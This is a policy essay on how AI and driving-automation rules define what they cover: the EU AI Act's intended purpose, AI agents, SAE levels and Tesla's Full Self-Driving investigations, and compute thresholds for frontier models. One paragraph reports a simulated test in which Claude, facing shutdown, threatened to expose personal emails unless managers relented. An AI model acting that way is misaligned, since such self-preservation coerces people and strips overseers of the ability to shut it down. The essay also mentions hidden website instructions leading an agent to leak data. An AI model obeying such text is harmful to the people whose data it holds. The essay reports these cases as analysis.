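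The drones and their software are identical in all three cases. However, the manufacturer had no duty under the Act to document an exclusively military product, so after the transfer the police may be responsible for a high-risk system with no technical file.

### The objection from AI agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act rests on assumptions that do not hold for agents. The Act assumes that a regulator can identify a system's boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that each risk can be attributed to an identifiable company or user. An agent's risks depend on how its developer built it, which tools it can use and where it operates. The company that trained the underlying model cannot foresee every combination of these.

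They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to suit employees, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who pressed for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried that version in its newsroom, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The purpose was the same in both places, and running a vending machine is not on any list of high-risk uses.

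In a more serious example, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to internal emails at a simulated company. After reading that managers planned to shut it down, Claude threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless the managers stopped. Nothing about the goal, which was to promote American industrial competitiveness, suggested blackmail. Access to the emails made it possible. A regulator would learn nothing about that access from a purpose statement such as "assists with business strategy".

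The Commission's draft deals with part of the objection. If several linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would classify them as one system, so a company couldn't avoid high-risk classification by having one agent read CVs and another sort them. The filter also wouldn't exempt an agent that performs only a small task within such a system. Gardhouse and colleagues also welcome the draft's rule on broadly marketed systems, because it was unclear whether authorities could look beyond a provider's description.

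All these rules still require a high-risk purpose from the list. An agent that buys office supplies with a company credit card has no such purpose, however high its spending limit. If its provider markets it for every kind of office work, the draft may classify it as high-risk because someone could use it to hire staff, but that has little to do with the danger that it will empty the account. The purpose of an agent's work can also change without anyone deciding that it should. For example, if a manager tells an office agent to "fill the vacancy by Friday", the agent may well rank the applicants even though the manager didn't ask it to.

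Even when the Act classifies an agent as high-risk, some of its duties fit badly. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and consistency. Gardhouse and colleagues consider accuracy a reasonable measure for image recognition or credit scoring, where a tester can compare outputs with a known answer, but much of what agents do has no single right answer. They think robustness comes closest to the real concern, though it is difficult to achieve.

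The separate duties for general-purpose models reduce the gap. Developers who follow the Code of Practice must test their most capable models with tools and as agents. Those tests can show what a model might do with access to a bank account, but a regulator can't learn from them which customers have given it that access.

### Classifying agents by what they can do

An alternative comes from Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, who work at Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Their Agentic Risk and Capability framework is a tool for organisations that build or deploy agents, not a proposal for a law. It traces risks to three sources:

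- **Components.** The language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
- **Design.** How agents work together, what each has permission to do, and how people monitor them.
- **Capabilities.** The actions that the system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has.

"Capability" has a narrower meaning in the framework than in a dangerous-capability test. A model may be able to write a press release, but it has the capability of "official communication" only if it can publish one in the organisation's name without human approval. This definition combines the model's skill with its permissions, so it suits agents.

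The framework lists 13 capabilities in three groups. Cognitive capabilities include planning and delegating work to other agents. Interaction capabilities include searching the internet, controlling a computer and making business transactions. Operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and managing computer systems. Khoo and colleagues prefer these categories to a list of tools because many search tools do the same job, while one connection to a code repository can allow both reading and changing code. They also expect people without technical training to find actions easier to understand than tools.

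An organisation uses the categories to build a register of risks. For each entry, it identifies the source of the risk, how the failure happens and what harm could result. For example, outsiders might use hidden instructions on a malicious website to manipulate an agent with internet access into leaking data. The register pairs each risk with technical controls, some mandatory. The organisation can look up which risks and controls to add if it gives the agent a new capability.

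The framework works well for the purchasing agent, because business transactions, internet access and perhaps official communication would each bring their own risks and controls, whatever the agent's stated purpose. It works less well for the chatbot that ranks applicants, which needs little more than the ability to read files and produce text. Khoo and colleagues argue that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier and need stricter controls. By that measure the chatbot looks fairly harmless, although it might screen thousands of people and reject women more often than men. The framework lists biased decisions among its possible harms and has organisations consider the domain and use case, but someone has to supply that context because the list of capabilities doesn't contain it.

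Counting capabilities can also mislead. An agent that can search the internet, read files and hold a conversation has more capabilities than one that can only make payments, but most finance directors would worry more about the one that makes payments. An agent's spending limits and the particular accounts it can access matter at least as much as the category of capability.

### The case for intended purpose

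Defenders of the Act's approach can point out that a provider knows its product's purpose before selling it, so it can classify the product, prepare the documents and carry out the assessment in advance. The classification then holds in all 27 member states. Permissions are much less stable, because a customer can connect an agent to a payroll system one day and disconnect it the next, perhaps without the provider ever knowing. If the legal class depended on permissions, a provider could not know at the time of sale which rules its product had to meet.

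Regulating by intended purpose also leaves most systems outside the high-risk category. The Commission says this holds even within the eight sensitive areas, and it defends the short list of high-risk uses on that ground. A classification based on what a model *can* do would treat the interview scheduler and the applicant ranker alike, since the same model can do both jobs, and small firms would then face heavy paperwork for harmless products.

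This defence is strong for products with one main use, such as a credit scorer. It is much weaker for a general chatbot because, under the draft guidelines, its purpose is inferred from broad marketing and foreseeable uses. A vendor that wants to keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class has to write exclusions into all its materials, and its customers may ignore them.

The argument about timing applies to providers of agents but not to deployers, because a company that gives an agent a credit card knows that it has done so. Lawmakers could keep intended purpose as the test for providers' obligations before a sale and add duties for deployers, such as setting a spending limit or logging transactions, that depend on the permissions they grant. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. But holding a company credit card is a permission rather than a use,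 so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make permissions a separate ground for classification.

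## Driving automation: levels assigned by the manufacturer

Rules for automated cars also depend on what a manufacturer states about its own product, much as the EU's AI Act depends on intended purpose. The manufacturer states how a person and the driving system divide the work of driving, using one of six levels from J3016, a voluntary standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. The April 2021 edition is titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*.

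### The six levels

The standard separates three parts of driving. The first is steering and controlling speed. The second is watching the road and responding to what happens there. The third, called fallback, is dealing with a failure or with conditions the system can't handle. The standard doesn't count choosing a destination as part of driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
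|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A person who takes over when asked | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

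The most important boundary for the person in the driver's seat is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must supervise constantly, even though the system steers and brakes. A Level 3 user can stop watching the road but must respond when the system prompts them to take over. A Level 4 user can fall asleep, because the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights. SAE calls systems at Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems.

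The levels describe individual features, so one car might offer Level 2 assistance on motorways, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 parking. Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment.

Levels 1 to 4 also need an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends a feature to work. These can include road type, weather, speed, time of day and a geographical boundary. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daylight and on prescribed roads.

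A level indicates little about a system's sophistication unless readers also know its operational design domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that handles open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore warns against reading the levels as a ranking. Manufacturers may also restrict a domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue.

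### Design intent instead of measurement

A level describes what the manufacturer intended the feature and its user to do. SAE holds that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, so its driving record doesn't automatically change that level. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it encounters a road it can't handle. The user of a Level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over even if they fall asleep. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

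The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium, likewise found that correct classification requires the manufacturer's description of proper use. Because the manufacturer assigns the level, this avoids the trouble that people in CSET's experiment had judging autonomy from a description.

However, manufacturers can't choose any label they like. If a feature occasionally relies on a remote person for fallback, SAE would classify it as Level 3 even if the company calls it Level 4. The 2016 US policy made manufacturers responsible for determining their own levels, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would review them and tell a company if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

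### Two cars on the same route

Suppose two cars drive the same route across a Californian city every day for a year, equally well and without a crash. One manufacturer sells its driving feature as Level 2 and the other as Level 4. Someone watching from the pavement could not tell which was which, but very different rules apply to the two cars.

| | Sold as Level 2 | Sold as Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
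| Person in the driver's seat | A driver, who must watch the road | A passenger, who may sleep |
| If the cameras fail | The driver takes over | The system must reach a minimal risk condition |
| California permits | No autonomous vehicle permit | Permits for testing and for public use |
| Crash reports to NHTSA | Serious crashes | Serious crashes, plus monthly reports on lesser ones |
| If the car runs a red light | The driver is responsible | There may be no human driver to hold responsible |

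The year of good driving doesn't settle which label is right. The two designs differ in what should happen when the system can't continue, and uneventful trips provide almost no evidence about that.

California's permit rules apply from about Level 3. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles there in 2025, according to state records cited in Particle.news' *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn Autopilot Ad Ruling* (2026). Meanwhile, its customers were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a feature that can steer, brake, change lanes and respond to traffic lights on city streets. Those trips didn't count as autonomous testing because Tesla classifies FSD as Level 2.

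The SAE roles in the table are technical, and courts decide legal responsibility separately. With a Level 2 feature, investigators look closely at what the driver did. After a Tesla Model 3 hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. A passenger in a robotaxi without pedals could not have done this. But a Level 2 label doesn't protect a manufacturer from every claim. *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse Full Self-Driving false advertising ruling* (2026) mentions a $243 million verdict in a case about a death involving Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance feature.

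### Crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers both Level 2 features and automated driving systems, so a company can't avoid it by classifying its system as Level 2. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a crash is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash led to a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag deployment, among other triggers. The 30-second window matters because a system might hand back control just before impact.

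NHTSA has changed the order several times. An amendment that took effect in May 2023 introduced a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). Despite speculation that the Trump administration would repeal the order, NHTSA kept it but relaxed it from June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes some of the reporting duties as significantly easier. In 2026 the agency sought approval to collect the reports for another three years, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported mandatory reporting.

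The crash reports describe what happened, but they depend on the manufacturer's classification. NHTSA found that companies had reported Level 2 features as automated driving systems, and vice versa, and has been working with them to correct the records. Such errors make comparisons between the two categories unreliable.

The public also sees only part of the record. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla had reported that one of its systems was engaged, but redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about them. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to be promoting FSD with misleading safety statistics, and that this exposed gaps in the agency's data.

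### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has used crash reports to open investigations into how FSD behaves. The first of two major investigations began in October 2024 and concerns poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its sensing system in 2021 and relies on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can impair. FSD is supposed to detect when this happens and warn the driver.

Four reported crashes prompted NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) records that the agency had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes.

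The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and investigators were considering whether six more crashes were related, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla submitted its report in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. This sequence is a good argument for prompt reporting, although it doesn't prove that the report caused the update. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine may be too low.

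The investigation was still open on July 2, 2026, when the agency sent Tesla more questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request states that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's view was impaired or that they had to intervene. The agency also asked for the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars with FSD, with Autopilot and under manual control, which is needed to tell whether nine crashes is a high or low rate.

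NHTSA opened the second investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths, among an estimated 2.88 million cars. Most of the incidents involved running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency understands that Tesla has since taken action there.

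Forty-four of the 58 incidents came from owners' complaints, and some of the details are allegations, so these figures do not measure a failure rate. They are better evidence that particular errors recur than that FSD drives worse than people do. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the crash order and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It had also held a series of meetings with Tesla by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

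NHTSA accepts in this investigation that Tesla calls FSD a Level 2 system and that the driver remains fully responsible, but it asks whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. If FSD suddenly turns into an oncoming lane, even an attentive driver may have no chance to correct it. Level 2 systems rely on driver supervision, and the agency can test whether that supervision works without deciding whether Tesla chose the right level.

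A newer case involves Tesla's robotaxis, which NHTSA treats as having an automated driving system. On October 9, 2026, the agency began evaluating a petition that alleges speeding in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, including Model Y cars, which Tesla also sells to the public with FSD. The file lists four incidents and no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. NHTSA's summary does not address whether a driver could have slowed the car, because an automated driving system is supposed to do all the driving.

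### The names on the product

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, objected to Tesla's marketing. Tesla sold a Level 2 feature as "Full Self-Driving Capability", and from May 2021 it also advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for everything from partial assistance to cars with no driver.

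The DMV filed accusations in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla responded that the agency had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for years, and that the case violated its right to free speech. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

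The DMV adopted the findings on December 16, 2025, but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla, which had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla would avoid suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

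Tesla sued anyway, alleging in a complaint dated February 13 that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The DMV's case changed what Tesla tells buyers in California, but not FSD's level or how the software drives.

### Can a manufacturer choose its own rules?

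Permits, reporting duties and responsibility depend on the level, so a manufacturer can reduce its obligations by calling a feature Level 2, no matter how much of the driving the feature does. The manufacturer also has the best evidence about its own intent.

Tesla's advertising strengthens this criticism. Tesla advertised a system designed to complete trips with no action from the driver, which sounds like Level 4 or 5, but described FSD to regulators as Level 2. The DMV found that the cars could not drive autonomously, which supports Level 2 as a description of what customers had bought. But under SAE's rule for prototypes, a Level 4 design remains Level 4 even while a person supervises it. A company that has paying customers supervise an early version of a driverless system could therefore present that version as a finished Level 2 product or as a Level 4 system under test. The choice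 depends on the company's plans, which outsiders can't easily check.

Defenders of design intent can reply that nobody knows how a system will perform before it is on the road. Serious crashes are rare, so a test fleet would take too long to reveal the rate. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If an automated system were equally dangerous, the chance that it would drive *n* miles without a fatal crash would be about

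P = e^(−n / 100,000,000).

The chance that a system only as safe as human drivers would have no fatal crash falls to 5% only after about 300 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive about that far without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its system was safer than human drivers. Any major software update could make some of the earlier miles irrelevant.

People in the car also need to know their role before they set off. If regulators moved a Level 4 feature down to Level 2 whenever its record worsened, a passenger used to sleeping in the car could become responsible for driving without knowing it. Conversely, a feature that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 trips may seem reliable enough to leave unsupervised, but over a million trips a day it would make 100 such mistakes.

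This is a convincing reason to use design intent to tell people what to do, but a weaker reason to let the label determine a company's obligations once millions of its cars are on the road and there are records of how they behave. SAE calls the levels descriptive and technical, and does not use them to impose requirements. Lawmakers could keep the levels for instructions to users and base reporting duties on how much of the driving a feature does and how widely customers use it.

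### Levels for software agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies a similar idea to software that carries out tasks for a user, defining five levels by the user's role. The examples in this table use a hypothetical agent that books business trips.

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user chooses each flight and tells the agent to fill in the form |
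| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan the trip together and share the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent arranges everything and asks before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays while the user can watch or stop it |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and its operating environment. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for permission at every step, or let a poor one run unattended. They also suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and environment. This would address part of the objection to self-assigned levels.

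The comparison with cars fails mainly because a general-purpose agent has no fixed operational design domain. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their own limits and to refuse to operate outside them. A motorway feature can use a map to check whether it is on a motorway. An office agent may handle a spreadsheet, an unfamiliar website and a colleague's private messages within one task, and its developer may not have anticipated any of them. Requiring the agent to ask before it makes payments protects a user who is booking a flight, but not one whose agent deletes the wrong folder while tidying a shared drive.

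Level 5 has no restricted domain either, but it still sets a standard, because a Level 5 car must cope wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could. There is no equivalent typically skilled person for computer use, which ranges from renaming files to preparing a company's tax return.

Fallback is also harder to define for an AI agent than for a car. A car whose cameras fail is usually safer stopped on the shoulder with its hazard lights on than still driving, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave both the old and the new copies incomplete. The safest way to stop depends on the task, so a developer can't specify one for every use in advance.

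Levels would work better for narrow agents. If a company limits an agent to matching invoices in one accounting system, the agent's permissions act as an enforceable domain. The company can then decide which mismatches need a person's approval and test what happens when the agent stops. If it later connects the agent to the bank account, the approval rules may no longer be adequate, even if the user's role is still "approver".

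## Training compute as the legal test for a frontier model

Laws on the most advanced AI models identify them by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model trained with more than a set number of FLOP counts as a "frontier model", or in EU terms a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties.

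Lawmakers worry about capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Training compute is only a proxy for capability, but a convenient one. According to the AI Act's preamble, developers have to allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell whether a model will exceed the threshold before there is a finished model to test. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) says legislators favour compute because it is also easy to count and hard to fake. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks and leaves electricity and cloud bills behind. Compute has also tracked capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) criticises compute thresholds but accepts that they made sense when a few laboratories ran a few very long computations and the results defined the frontier.

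### Estimating the number

A common estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

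A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. The same model would have crossed the EU's threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and would need about 42 trillion to reach California's.

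The formula covers only the first and usually largest stage of training. It also needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Outsiders often have to guess both N and D because many developers keep them secret. A rough guess is enough to tell which side of the legal threshold a model falls on, unless the model is close to it.

### The EU's presumption

The AI Act treats training compute as evidence for its legal test, which is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model that generates text, images or video is general-purpose.

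When a provider notifies the Commission, it can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk despite its training compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) describes this as demonstrating that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. For example, a developer whose long training run produced a mediocre model could submit its benchmark results. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification.

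The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex also lists the model's reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but no sooner than six months after the designation.

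The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The AI Act mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), a foundation model counts as a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. A developer can't avoid the definition by showing that its model performs badly, and the state has no power to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of the definition, but the threshold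 itself is written into the statute.

SB 53's strictest rules apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with annual gross revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has fewer duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally also set a floor of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315 (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The law uses the same compute threshold and also applies a revenue test only to large developers.

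Even with the compute threshold settled, regulators still have to decide which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws, includes this among the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years.

### The federal bills in December 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress has three serious proposals on frontier AI. None is law. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the 10^26 line and then sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

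| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

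The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier draft from Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, applied a $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer. That draft would not have covered a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. The July text puts such a laboratory in the lowest tier.

Under that text, a new under secretary of commerce would update the thresholds to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. The official could only raise the thresholds, which is odd because such advances let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, and that is a reason to lower them. An earlier bill from 2025 was even more rigid. The energy secretary could propose a new compute-based definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved, according to Biometric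 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

It is also unclear whose operations count. The July definition adds the original training run to any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up downloads a public model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, then uses another 10^22, a few days' computing, to adapt it to legal work. The start-up becomes a frontier developer if it has to include the original run, but is far below the threshold if only its own operations count.

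Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name on it. The other two proposals arrived in the first days of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the text of their SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues compare the three by what they require, not by how they define the models they cover. Those requirements affect how accurate a scope test needs to be:

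- **FRONTIER** is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. A developer that the July line covers by mistake mostly has to write reports, unless it is also large.
- **MONITOR** would require approval before release. If its scope test covered a harmless model, the developer would have to wait for permission to sell it.
- **SAFE** would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before they use or release them. The government could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to development. Compute is an obvious input, so the bill could lead to a cap on a number that other laws use only to decide who is covered.

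None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a federal definition would apply alongside California's.

The next table applies three of the tests to four invented models. The FRONTIER column uses the July text.

| Model and developer | EU | California | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP; annual revenue of $3 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP, distilled from a much larger model; same company | Covered as a general-purpose model; systemic risk only if designated | Not covered | Not covered |
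| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; no revenue, $3 billion spent on AI | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, but not large | Lowest tier |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP; annual revenue of $3 billion, $12 billion spent on AI in three years | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Very large |

### How twenty other jurisdictions define the models they govern

Compute thresholds are rarer than the American and European debate suggests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, read laws, guidance, strategies and bills from the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China because they were studying places that host no frontier developer. They sorted each definition of general-purpose AI, or of a subclass such as generative AI, by how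 it brings a system into scope:

- **Definition-based:** the system matches a written description.
- **Output-modality-based:** it produces a certain kind of content, such as synthetic images.
- **Capability-based:** it crosses a numerical threshold, such as training compute or number of parameters.
- **Designation-based:** a public authority has named it.
- **Use-context-based:** someone deploys it in a certain way or place.

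Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition by the end of July 2026; Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Fifteen of the seventeen relied only on a written description, the kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also used a numerical threshold and a power to designate models, and only South Korea used the context of use.

A company in the other fifteen jurisdictions has to decide whether a description fits its product, often with little help from the law. Of the 20 binding instruments in the study, 15 impose duties without defining general-purpose AI. Definitions are more common in strategies and guidance, which carry no penalties. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative of the world, and they built their framework partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. Even so, a threshold gives a provider a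 number to compare with its own records.

However, the label "capability-based" is misleading for compute thresholds. Compute measures the operations used to train a model, while capability is what a competent user can get the model to do. One developer can waste 10^26 operations on poor data, and another can reach the same ability with a hundredth of the compute by copying a better model. Applying California's definition does not require observing what either model does. Parameter count, which Schwab and colleagues put in the same category, describes a model's size and is an even less direct measure of what it can do.

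The label fits the EU better, because a provider there can contest the presumption with evidence about capabilities, and the Commission can act on such evidence even when a model is below the threshold. "Resource-based" would be a clearer name for the threshold itself. Someone using the data to find countries that regulate by capability might see two in the table and conclude that both governments require evidence of what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues also use compute as a proxy for capability. They treat France and Canada as hosting no frontier developer because the estimated compute of models from Mistral AI and Cohere falls below California's threshold, which they call a "capability frontier".

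### How a capable model can stay below the line

Distillation clearly illustrates how a capable model can stay below a compute threshold. A developer has a large "teacher" model answer millions of questions and trains a smaller "student" on the answers. A student with 20 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of California's threshold, if the count covers only the student's training. The student won't match its teacher at everything, but it may match it at the one task that worries a regulator. The Center for Data Innovation lists other methods with similar results, such as pruning, which removes parts of a trained model. New York's original wording would have covered some of these cases.

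SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the compute total, but an operation spent practising on programming problems with automatically checked answers may improve a model's hacking more than one spent training on web pages. The 400-billion-parameter model could go through 6 × 10^25 operations of such practice, more than its original training used, and its total would still be just under 10^26. That practice might completely change its abilities without changing its legal status in California. The simple formula also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer has to count the operations used to produce the model's attempts as well as those used to learn from them.

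Developers and users can also add capability after training. They can let a model reason at greater length, have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to tools and memory. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Repeated attempts also help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise. A program can test whether attack code runs, but picking the best of a thousand legal arguments is much harder.

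Adding this compute to the legal total would not help. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model makes 10,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, it uses

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about two millionths of the compute used in its training. That could be enough to find a software flaw, but it would not noticeably change the total. Nor can a developer know before release how much computing its customers will spend on a question. Ansari found no obligation tied to this kind of compute in the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order of 2023 or Britain's emerging rules.

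### A fixed line and a growing number of models

Critics also object that a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the count would almost double each year. Epoch had already counted 33 models from 12 developers above the EU's lower threshold by June 2025.

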